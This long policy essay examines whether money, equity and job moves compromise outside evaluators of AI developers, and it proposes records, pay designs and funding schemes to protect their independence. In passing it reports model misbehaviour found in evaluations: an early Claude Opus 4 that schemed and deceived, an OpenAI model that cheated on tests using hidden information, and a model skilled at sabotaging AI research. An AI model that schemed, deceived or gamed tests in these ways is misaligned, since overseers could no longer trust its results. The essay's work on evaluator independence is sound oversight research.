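Evaluators have to hire from the same small group of researchers as the companies they test. Kahn notes that few people have the mix of skills needed for AI auditing, and that the companies they would audit often lure them away with lucrative offers.

Low salaries are not the main problem at METR. METR's *Careers* promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and its job advertisements have offered up to $503,000. OpenAI advertised $295,000 to $445,000 for a safety researcher, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers because it is short of talent, not money, although she described money as a constraint on recruitment in the earlier fundraising post.

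METR can match a developer's salary, but it has no shares to offer. If it gave the whole $71 million to its roughly 35 employees, each would get a one-time payment of about $2 million, less than a quarter of the average Anthropic employee's unvested options. AVERI could offer even less. Its target of $13 million for 14 staff over two years comes to about $464,000 per person a year, which must also cover all its other costs.

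OpenAI has hired people from organisations that test its models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper on reading models' written reasoning, lists Tomek Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI and were among the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026. Besiroglu left Epoch in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI models. Its natural customers are AI developers.

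Each of these moves took an experienced researcher away from an outside evaluator, but that doesn't mean the researcher had gone easy on a future employer. Korbak and Balesni went on to criticise OpenAI in public. A former evaluator inside a developer may also understand better than most colleagues what outsiders need to see. But Korbak and Balesni are well known because they were dismissed, so their cases are weak evidence about evaluators who moved and kept quiet. Evaluators who still hope to move may be a greater risk, like the credit analysts who inflated ratings of their future employers.

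People also move from developers to evaluators. Barnes and Brundage both worked at OpenAI before they founded organisations to check companies like it. Wealth from equity may make such moves easier, because someone who has sold a few million dollars of shares can afford to join a nonprofit. Anyone who keeps their shares brings a conflict of interest. Barnes sold hers, and Apollo's rules would bar an employee with a stake in OpenAI from working on an OpenAI evaluation.

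A developer could also buy an evaluator outright. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal is strong evidence that Goodfire's leaders care about more than money. But Goodfire's investors and staff now know roughly what OpenAI might pay for their shares, and the company is one of the four now assessing OpenAI's models. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

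### Findings that developers did not want

Several outside evaluators have published findings that embarrassed a developer, so money and access have not completely captured them. In May 2025 Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4 included Apollo Research's advice not to release an early version of the model, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often in tests. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 explained that the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo thought it would learn little without much longer experiments. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please its client could instead have reported that it had found nothing alarming.

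Epoch went further in April 2025, when it published a result well below its funder's own figure. It tested the public version of o3 on FrontierMath and got about 10%, compared with the roughly 25% OpenAI had announced. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have given the model more computing per problem and had used a different set of problems, so the gap didn't prove that OpenAI had exaggerated. Publishing the score is still good evidence that the funding had not made Epoch unwilling to release an awkward result, though Epoch was under close scrutiny by then because the arrangement had become public three months earlier.

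METR reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by using hidden information. It also published a long study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The report alarmed many researchers, and Boise State Public Radio notes that some people want new rules against letting AI build more powerful AI.

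This finding may not have been as unwelcome to Anthropic as it sounds. thezvi points out that the company had been saying similar things, and investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast. Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR disclosed the redactions, but readers can't judge whether the missing parts were more embarrassing than the rest.

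A finding that a model is dangerous can also advertise its abilities. For example, Apollo reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better than people at sabotaging AI research in Apollo's tests. A developer would find it harder to benefit from a report that it had broken its own safety rules. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

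These cases rule out complete capture, but they are weak evidence against partial capture. Suppose an evaluator finds ten serious problems, publishes eight and softens two to protect its access. Readers see eight criticisms and reasonably conclude that the evaluator is independent, although the two softened ones may have been the most important. Readers learn even less when a company withdraws silently. All four companies named in METR's risk report stayed to the end, but under its rules, readers would not have learned of a fifth that withdrew before approving the release of its private information.

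## Observable signs that payment has captured an assessor

Outsiders can't tell from an assessor's published criticisms whether it softened other criticisms, so they need other evidence. The easiest to find is financial. An assessor may own shares in the developer, earn most of its income from one client, or get a bonus if a model launches on time. These signs of exposure show that the assessor has a motive to be lenient. Signs of effect are patterns in its work that would be less likely if the money had made no difference.

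### Signs of exposure

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk report is adequate. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns a founder's stake in the company. The policy holds outside reviewers to a stricter standard, barring them and everyone above them in their own organisation from having any financial interest in Anthropic. This is clear evidence of exposure to a financial conflict of interest, but not that either approver has passed a report they should have rejected.

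The largest client's share of an evaluator's income is a simple measure of dependence. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers whose revenue and success "depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies". Read literally, that would still allow an evaluator that gets 90% of its income from developers. Pay tied to a release date would appear in an assessor's bonus terms, which outsiders rarely see.

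People easily mistake an assessor's financial exposure to a company for capture by it. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed in a post with nearly five million views that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund foundations that support METR, and that METR's reviews of Anthropic are suspiciously positive. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays the claim without verifying it. It also cites a Forbes estimate that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which could have been worth over $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz has said that a foundation holds all the shares and that he does not personally benefit from them.

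Even if Bass has traced the money correctly, he has shown only a possible motive. He would also need to show that METR's reviews were more favorable than the evidence justified, and at least one was not especially favorable. METR (2026) wrote in May that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### Signs of effect

Every sign in the table has an innocent explanation, so none of them proves capture by itself.

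| Sign | What to measure | Who could see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results cluster just inside a threshold | How many results fall just below the limit, compared with independent repeats | Anyone with enough published results and repeats | Developers slow down or add safeguards near the limit |
| Thresholds loosen as models approach them | Date and direction of each change, and the test results known that day | Outsiders see the changes, insiders see the results | The old threshold was badly written |
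| Adverse findings disappear before publication | Differences between dated drafts, and who asked for them | The assessor and the developer | The finding was wrong or confidential, or the developer fixed the problem |
| Private worry, public reassurance | What the same people wrote about the same model in private and in public | Colleagues, courts, reviewers with access | The public statement is shorter or covers a different model |
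| Criticism follows vesting or share sales | Dates of criticism and dates when each critic could sell | The company, which holds the equity records | People often leave after vesting and can then speak more freely |
| Favourable reports precede a job at the assessed firm | The assessor's verdicts compared with other people's on the same models, before and after job talks | The evaluator and the new employer | People apply to companies they already admire |
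| Errors all run one way | The direction of every error found later | Anyone who can repeat the work | Reviewers look harder for errors that hide danger |

### An estimate just below the threshold

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to make two years' worth of normal progress in one, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic must get a full outside review if it heavily redacts a risk report on such a model. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it must also delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

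In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

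One result of 1.97 is not a cluster, and a number that rises steadily towards two has to pass through 1.97 at some point. If a fifth of honest results fell that close below the limit, six or more out of ten would do so less than 1% of the time, so finding that many would be good evidence of a problem. But Anthropic publishes a risk report only every three to six months, so ten results for one threshold would take more than two years to collect. The Gujarat researchers could show that their auditors' cluster was false because they had thousands of readings, many of which had been independently repeated.

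The true figure is also very uncertain. thezvi quotes METR's later estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Someone with a reason to prefer a figure below two could honestly choose one from that range. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment and was writing in a personal capacity, concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also quotes Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so Anthropic was not hiding from investors how close it was.

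### Private doubts and public statements

The difference between the two versions of the August report is more informative than the number. Brinsa reports that Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which supports what it told the public. Public readers got the company's best guess but not how uncertain it was. This is a mild but documented AI example of private worry alongside public reassurance, and the need to summarise a long technical argument could explain it.

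In November, anonymous employees told Axios that unreleased models might be too dangerous to release. This is weaker evidence of capture, which would require the same people to have worried in private and written something reassuring for the public. These employees may never have written a safety report.

An observer also has to work out which statements would benefit the assessor financially. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported that warnings about powerful models could help the companies present themselves as cautious market leaders just before they sold shares to the public. If such warnings raise the share price, a captured assessor might exaggerate a danger. Some staff reject the financial motive. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic safety employee, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival,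 according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. He may well mean it, but the claim is untested because nobody had offered him that exchange.

### Thresholds that move

Anthropic records changes to its policy in a public changelog, so outsiders can compare their dates with the release of new models. On 8 July 2026, a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report, the company revised its threshold for automated research. Under the revision, the threshold does not count as crossed if AI progress is constant or slowing overall, even if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI doubled it back to the old rate, the threshold would not be crossed.

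Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect AI progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating, which has been hard to define. This is plausible, since people tend to find problems in a definition only when they have to apply it. However, a company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold would make the same change at the same time. Someone with the internal data could tell these explanations apart by applying the old wording to the July models. If those models would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the revision would look much more suspicious.

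A fair test should also count changes in both directions. The July revision cut the number of employees guaranteed to see an unredacted risk report from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200. But it also required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version, and an April revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. Its stated reason was that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could end up in the lead.

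Such changes are evidence about the company's leaders more than about its assessors, because Amodei and the safety officer propose them and the board approves them after consulting the trust. A safety researcher who honestly applies a loosened threshold has not been captured, even though the published result will be more favourable.

### What changed between drafts

METR's review of the February risk report is the clearest public record of adverse findings disappearing between drafts, though the reason appears innocent. Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

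One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. It also noted that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements, which made the result sound slightly more reassuring. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points, so it prepared a second version of its review without these criticisms. It published both versions, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the differences in an appendix, so readers can see what METR removed and why.

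Anthropic could still veto the whole review in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company had made no redactions and that their conclusions had not changed. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that the removals had not affected the report's conclusions or tone. Such statements are useful, but they cover only changes made after the first draft. An assessor who expects a veto may leave a finding out from the start, and comparing drafts would not reveal it.

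Redactions are harder to judge when they remove the main evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

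An assessor could tell readers whether each redacted item raised or lowered its estimate of the risk, without revealing the item. If Anthropic had removed 20 alarming items and two reassuring ones, and the remaining items were evenly mixed, commercial secrecy would be a less convincing explanation for the redactions.

### Errors in one direction

The staff survey also shows how errors can all favour the same conclusion. Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no", left out the word "modest", and gave the survey a title and introduction that METR thought might encourage low estimates. Anthropic asked for clarification only from staff whose answers implied a higher risk.

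Checking only the worrying answers can bias a survey's result even if nobody pressures anyone. Suppose 30 of 100 employees say a model is dangerous, 70 say it is safe, and a fifth of each group misunderstood the question and meant the opposite. If the company checks only the 30 worrying answers, six people change theirs and 24 still say the model is dangerous. If it checks everyone, 14 people also change their answers from safe to dangerous, which gives the true figure of 38.

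If honest errors were equally likely to overstate and understate risk, four independent errors would all understate it one time in 16. These four errors were not fully independent, because they came from one survey and the report on it. METR was also looking for weaknesses in an argument that the risk was very low, so it was more likely to notice errors that favoured that argument. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, although it saw only summaries of those conversations.

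Some disclosures suggest that payment has not captured an assessor. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons misuse. An assessor who only wanted to protect the company would have had good reason to leave this out.

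People can easily choose examples to support either view. In autumn 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, published a list of nine actions that he thought conflicted with its stated concern for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei responded with his own list of costly safety measures, such as waiting from February to June to make Anthropic's Mythos-class models generally available. To count errors fairly, a researcher would have to decide in advance which documents to examine and what counts as an error, and then include every error found.

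### Vesting dates and new jobs

There is much less evidence on the timing of criticism because vesting dates are normally private. Jacob Coxon spoke out two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, which is a counterexample to the idea that staff wait for their equity to vest before criticising, but one person can't establish a pattern. If 30 safety employees criticised a company over several years, and 20 of them did so in the three months after a large vesting date, their equity would be a likely cause of the timing. A researcher would still have to separate those who had resigned from those who were still employed, because leaving a job makes criticism easier for many reasons.

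Moves from evaluators to developers, such as Tomek Korbak's and Mikita Balesni's, are easier to find than vesting dates, but a move alone doesn't show leniency. The credit rating studies found favouritism by comparing an analyst's ratings with another agency's ratings of the same company. To do the same for AI evaluators, a researcher would need two assessments of the same model and the names of the people who wrote each one. METR named the three contributors to its October review, so this comparison would be possible if another evaluator had examined the same evidence.

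### How much a favourable report should change one's mind

A favourable report is weak evidence of capture because honest assessors write them too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 200 out of 1,000 assessors are captured, so the probability that a randomly chosen one is captured is 20%. Captured assessors write a favourable report 95% of the time and the others 80% of the time, because most models they examine are acceptable. If each writes one report, 190 captured assessors and 640 others will be favourable. The probability that the author of a favourable report is captured is

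190 / (190 + 640) = 23%

Each further favourable report multiplies the odds of capture by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. Ten independent ones raise the probability to 58%.

A backcheck by someone with no stake can be far more informative than a favourable report. Suppose 200 of 1,000 assessors are captured, and backchecks find a serious discrepancy for half of them but only a tenth of the others. That would be 100 captured assessors and 80 others, so a single discrepancy raises the probability of capture from 20% to 56%, almost as much as ten favourable reports would.

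| Evidence | Probability of capture |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One favourable report | 23% |
| Ten independent favourable reports | 58% |
| One unfavourable report | 6% |
| Ten favourable reports and one unfavourable | 26% |
| One backcheck discrepancy | 56% |
| Ten favourable reports and one discrepancy | 87% |

In this example, one unfavourable report cancels out about eight favourable ones. That gives too much credit to an assessor that publishes harsh findings on minor matters and softens its findings on important ones. The figure for ten favourable reports is probably also too high, because one team using the same methods on similar models does not produce independent results. If its ten reports count as only three independent ones, the probability is 30%.

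Reports are also difficult to classify as favourable or unfavourable. METR agreed in May that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said that Anthropic had not provided enough evidence to show this. Classifying that review as favourable would raise the estimated probability of capture to 23%, while classifying it as unfavourable would lower it to 6%.

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If someone first assumed that 5% of assessors were captured, the backcheck discrepancy would raise the probability that this assessor was captured to only 21%. A discrepancy can also have an ordinary technical cause, as the one in Epoch's retest of o3 may have had. Such a discrepancy might be only slightly more likely if the assessor were captured.

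### Comparing paid and unpaid assessors

To show that payment changes assessments, researchers need to know what the same assessor, or a very similar one, would have concluded without it. They would learn little from comparing Apollo, which charges developers, with METR, which does not, because the two usually test different things and METR also relies on free tokens from developers.

A better comparison would have two evaluators assess the same model with the same access, without seeing each other's work. A coin toss would decide which one the developer paid, and an independent fund would pay the other the same amount. Suppose they did this for 20 models and their verdicts always differed. If who paid made no difference, the evaluator paid by the developer would be more lenient in about ten cases. The chance of it being more lenient in 15 or more would be only about 2%, so that many would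 be strong evidence that who paid affected the verdicts.

This would test only the effect of the fee, because both evaluators might still hope for the developer's business next year and would need the developer to grant them access again. The comparison also can't show which verdict was right. To help determine that, researchers could secretly plant a dangerous behaviour in some of the models and record which evaluators found and reported it.

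A recent change in METR's terms offers a weaker test. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams and agreed that METR could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. If METR's next reviews are harsher, one reason may be that Anthropic can no longer veto them. But METR will also see more, and the models will have changed, so it might find more problems even if the veto never influenced it.

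### Before and after selling shares

Researchers could measure the effect of equity by asking the same safety staff to judge test results before and after they sell their shares. The researchers would need two sets of results of similar difficulty, and would show each set first to a random half of the staff. Otherwise a change in the average risk estimate might only mean that the second set was more alarming.

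The better comparison is between staff who were allowed to sell their shares and staff who were not. Comparing people who sold with people who kept their shares would be misleading, because employees who are worried about the company may be more likely to sell. Anthropic's 2025 offer required two years of service, so researchers could have compared employees just above and just below that limit. Suppose the average risk estimate rose from 3% to 5% among those who could sell and from 3% to 4% among those who could not. The one-percentage-point difference between those increases would be the estimated effect of being able to sell.

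Few safety staff would be close to the limit in any one offer, so researchers would probably have to combine several offers or companies. Anthropic's preset trading plans could provide more cases. Staff fix their sale dates at least a month in advance, so they can't time a sale in response to a new test result. Selling reduces a person's stake in the company, but it also gives them enough cash to leave, which might make them bolder regardless of the share price. If their risk estimates rose after a sale, researchers would know that money had mattered, but not which of these two changes was the cause.

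### Records that outsiders would need

Researchers could carry out most of these tests only with records that developers and evaluators now keep largely private:

- The names of everyone who wrote, reviewed or approved an assessment, with their vested and unvested equity at the time and any bonus tied to a release.
- The dates when they could sell shares and when they did.
- Each evaluator's fees, credits and donations from a developer or its staff, as a share of its total income.
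- Dated drafts, with every change the developer requested and the reason.
- Every version of a threshold, with the test results the company had when it changed the wording.
- Original survey answers, before anyone asked staff to clarify them.
- The date when an assessor first discussed a job with the firm, and the date when they stopped assessing it.
- A list of all assessments started, including those that a developer or evaluator later abandoned.

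Some of this information would identify people even without their names. In a safety team of 20, colleagues could easily guess who owned $50 million of shares and gave the lowest risk estimate. Instead of releasing the full records, a developer could give them to an outside researcher, who would publish only averages and the method used to calculate them.

The list of abandoned assessments would not need to include personal information. Readers would interpret an evaluator's 12 published reports on a developer's models very differently if they knew the evaluator had started 20 assessments rather than 12.

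## Rules and pay designs meant to protect independence

Publishing such records would make capture easier to detect, but assessors would still have financial reasons to be lenient. Developers could remove some of those reasons by paying their safety staff differently, and lawmakers could limit the financial ties between developers and auditors.

### Cash instead of equity

Paying safety staff in cash removes their direct stake in the share price, but how much it reduces their fear of dismissal depends on when the company pays. Suppose a developer replaces a four-year, $4 million grant of shares with cash. If it pays $83,333 a month, a researcher dismissed after two years keeps $2 million. If it pays everything at the end of the fourth year, the same researcher loses the $2 million earned so far. Late payment helps keep people in the job, but it also gives managers far more power over them.

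A company could avoid most of this problem by promising that anyone it dismisses will receive the part they have earned, unless an outside panel finds serious misconduct. Staff who resigned would still lose the money, so they would have a reason to stay. The company would sometimes have to pay millions of dollars to a researcher it dismissed for careless work. But a panel would be useful in disputes like the one over Korbak, Wang and Balesni, because it could examine evidence the company won't publish.

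Cash does not stop people from hoping for promotion or, as with the E-Settle agents on a flat fee, from favouring their own side.

### Forced sales and blind trusts

A developer could instead keep paying safety staff in shares but require them to sell the shares as soon as they vest. The staff would then hold no vested shares, and the proceeds would give them savings to live on if they resigned. They would still have unvested shares to lose, which accounted for most of the safety lead's expected loss in the earlier example.

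Forced sales can be very expensive for staff when the share price is rising. Anthropic's share price more than tripled between the April 2026 tender offer and the listing. If Anthropic had forced only its safety staff to sell then, they would have missed this gain while their colleagues on product teams got it. They would also have owed tax sooner. US government officials who must sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone the tax on their gains, but company employees can't.

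In a blind trust, a trustee manages someone's investments without telling them what it buys or sells. This works poorly for a person whose wealth is almost all in one company. A researcher who puts Anthropic shares into a trust knows what it holds at the start, and a lock-up would stop the trustee from selling the shares. A trust becomes more useful once the lock-up ends, because the trustee has no inside information and could probably sell at times when the researcher could not. The researcher's conflict would end only when the trustee had sold the shares and said so.

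### Shares that pay out only if nothing goes wrong

A company could also make equity depend on safety, for example by promising an assessor $2 million of shares that vest after five years only if the company's models have caused no serious incident. This seems to give the assessor a direct reason to prevent accidents, and in Bierstaker's experiment, long-term options made audit committee members more supportive of the auditor.

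However, when serious incidents are rare, the design rewards an assessor far more for concealing one than for preventing one. If the chance of an incident is 1% a year, the shares will vest about 95% of the time even if the assessor does nothing to reduce the risk. Halving the risk raises this to about 97.5%, which is worth roughly $49,000 to the assessor, or less than $10,000 a year. But an assessor who discovers in the fourth year that an incident has already happened would lose the whole $2 million by reporting it.

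The company could promise to pay anyone who reported an incident, and an outside body could decide whether one had occurred. That would remove much of the reason to hide incidents, but the assessor would still have a reason to argue that a borderline case was not serious.

### Who sets the pay, and whom the company hires

Since 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, has recommended that banks set the pay of risk-control staff independently of the business areas they oversee. An AI developer could do the same by having a committee outside its product teams set the salaries, bonuses and new equity grants of safety staff. Product managers could then no longer punish an assessor with a smaller grant the following year. The committee would also need to control promotions, since Moody's analysts who were more pessimistic than others had worse careers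 there.

A committee of outsiders would know little about each researcher's work, so it might follow the managers' advice. It could ask other safety researchers for reviews instead. At Anthropic, members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be better suited to serve on the committee than the outside directors, who receive stock. Even with such a committee, assessors paid in equity would still gain from a higher share price.

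The interview question that Fore reports, about Anthropic's stock falling to zero, is meant to influence who joins. It is easy to ask and may put off people who care only about money. But most candidates don't yet own any of the shares, so even someone who answers sincerely and without coaching may feel differently four years later with $8 million at stake.

Letting new safety staff choose between shares and cash of equal value once hired would reveal more. Those who chose cash would also give up their direct stake in the share price.

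### Auditors who own shares

Outside auditors can own shares in a developer too, especially if they used to work there. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that lead auditors own no direct equity in the company they audit. Others working on the audit could own shares if they disclosed them.

Many experts on the most advanced models hold equity in the companies that build them, so the paper does not propose excluding every shareholder. Doing so might leave too few qualified auditors. Former employees of private companies may also be unable to sell their shares quickly.

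The compromise is reasonable while auditors are scarce, but it protects only part of the work. If a team member with $5 million of shares runs the most important test, the lead auditor may never learn that the test was too easy. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

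US rules for financial auditors are stricter. The audit firm, everyone on the audit team and their immediate families may not directly own any shares in a client. The ban also covers the other partners in the lead partner's office and the people who supervise the team.

AI evaluators have already adopted a similar rule. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, SecureBio and Brundage's institute AVERI, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard bars people from helping to evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member own direct equity in it. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose other conflicts and refuse payments that depend on results. SecureBio, which follows the standard, does not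 let developers redact its results to hide poor performance.

AEF-1's rule suggests that evaluators can find enough people without shares to test a model. An audit of a whole company needs a larger team, so Brundage and colleagues' concern may still be justified. A time limit on the exception would help. For example, team members could keep disclosed shares only until their next chance to sell.

Indirect ownership is a much smaller problem. Anthropic's shares are now in major stock indexes, so many auditors will own some through a pension or an index fund. If Anthropic made up 3% of a fund in which an auditor had $500,000, a 5% fall in its shares would cost the auditor $750.

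### Dependence on one client and changes of job

An auditor with no shares in a developer can still depend on it for income. According to Brundage and colleagues, rules in other industries typically treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a figure for AI, because there may be too few developers for auditors to stay below these limits. If several developers paid an audit firm equal fees and it had no other income, it would need at least seven of them to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%.

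They suggest either raising the limit or having evaluators do more work for other kinds of client. For example, an evaluator that charges one developer $1.6 million a year would need a total annual income of more than $10.7 million to keep that developer's share below 15%. That would be hard for a small nonprofit to reach. A large accounting firm could reach it, but might also want to sell the developer consulting services worth far more than the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditing and consulting to be strictly separated.

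Financial auditors also face limits on changing jobs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, bars an audit firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or head of finance worked on that company's audit at the firm during the previous year. People who move from a client to its audit firm may not help audit a period when they worked for the client.

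Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for AI auditing too, both for people who leave a developer to become auditors and for auditors who leave to join a developer. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, they would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors, but not lead the audit. AI changes so quickly that even one year is a long time to wait. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading developers, so someone who waited a year would miss about six releases. A wait before joining a developer does more to prevent favouritism than a wait after leaving one, because the credit analysts' favouritism began before they changed jobs.

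### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Banning auditors from owning shares in a developer does little if the developer can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026 but did not recommend a particular way of paying auditors because there is little evidence about which works best. The main options differ in who chooses the auditor, where the money comes from and which conflict of interest remains.

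| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main remaining conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract | The developer | The developer | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Public audit | A government body | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The government may want its own AI industry to succeed, and its staff may want jobs at developers |
| Pooled fund | An independent administrator | All developers, through compulsory fees | Developers may lobby over fees and who runs the fund |
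| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of the developer's premium | The insurer wants the developer's business and loses nothing beyond the policy limit |

A public body could audit the few companies that build the most advanced models, if it could hire enough experts. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, but its US counterpart has far less. Kalkar and colleagues point out that salary caps and political changes can also weaken a public body.

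A government can control who does an audit without paying for it. The UK's financial regulator can order a review of a bank by an outside expert and choose the expert itself. The bank pays for the review whether or not the regulator chooses the expert.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund to pay what they call independent verification organisations, which are licensed private bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. The fund would work as follows:

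1. The law requires developers to pay fees in advance, based on the amount and difficulty of the work.
2. Qualified evaluators submit plans and prices, and an independent committee chooses among them. If several qualify, it can rotate the work.
3. A developer can object if it documents a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but it cannot choose its preferred evaluator.
4. The fund pays for completed stages of the work. It pays no more for a favourable result or for finding more faults.
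5. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator can block.

The first three steps would remove most of an evaluator's reason to please one developer, and the reserve would pay for backchecks. This design is fairly close to the successful reform in Gujarat, although that experiment could not isolate the effect of central assignment. Evaluators would still need the committee's approval to get more work. If the committee wanted to avoid legal fights with developers, it could gradually favour lenient evaluators without taking any money from a developer.

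Kalkar and colleagues cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US audit firms, as a precedent for compulsory fees. But listed companies' fees to the PCAOB pay for the inspections, and the companies still hire their own auditors. US drug companies' fees are a better precedent, because they help pay for the government's review of new drugs and the companies do not choose the reviewer.

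Money is probably not the main obstacle to pooled funding. A fee of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue of about $35 billion would raise $35 million a year, more than five times AVERI's planned annual spending. In 2026 Anthropic supported pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. But the fund's design matters a lot, and proposals differ on the role of developers. One published by Tech Policy Press would have them start a fund through the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry body, while Kalkar and colleagues would keep companies out of the fund's management.

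### Whether insurers would be stricter

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that governments should require developers to buy liability insurance instead of letting them choose who certifies their safety. The insurer would have to pay people the developer harms, so it could lose its own money if it underestimated the danger.

Suppose an insurer charges a developer $15 million a year for a policy that pays up to $1 billion. If the chance of a billion-dollar accident is 1% a year, the insurer will pay an average of $10 million a year in claims and keep $5 million. If it has underestimated the risk and the true chance is 2%, it will lose an average of $5 million a year. An auditor that underestimated the risk would still collect its fee, so the insurer has a much better reason to look for hidden dangers.

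Insurance can also encourage safety measures that benefit many people. Another post from the Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which helps protect its neighbours. One homeowner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' safety, but a company that insures the whole street saves money on all the houses. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for better tests that all of them could use.

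But insurers would have conflicts of interest too. Suppose the accident would do $20 billion of damage. A safety measure that cuts its probability from 1% to 0.5% would save the public an average of $100 million a year, but it would save the insurer only $5 million because the policy pays no more than $1 billion. If the measure cost the developer $50 million a year, the insurer could not offer a discount large enough to persuade the developer to adopt it. An insurer that made the measure compulsory might lose the customer to a less demanding competitor.

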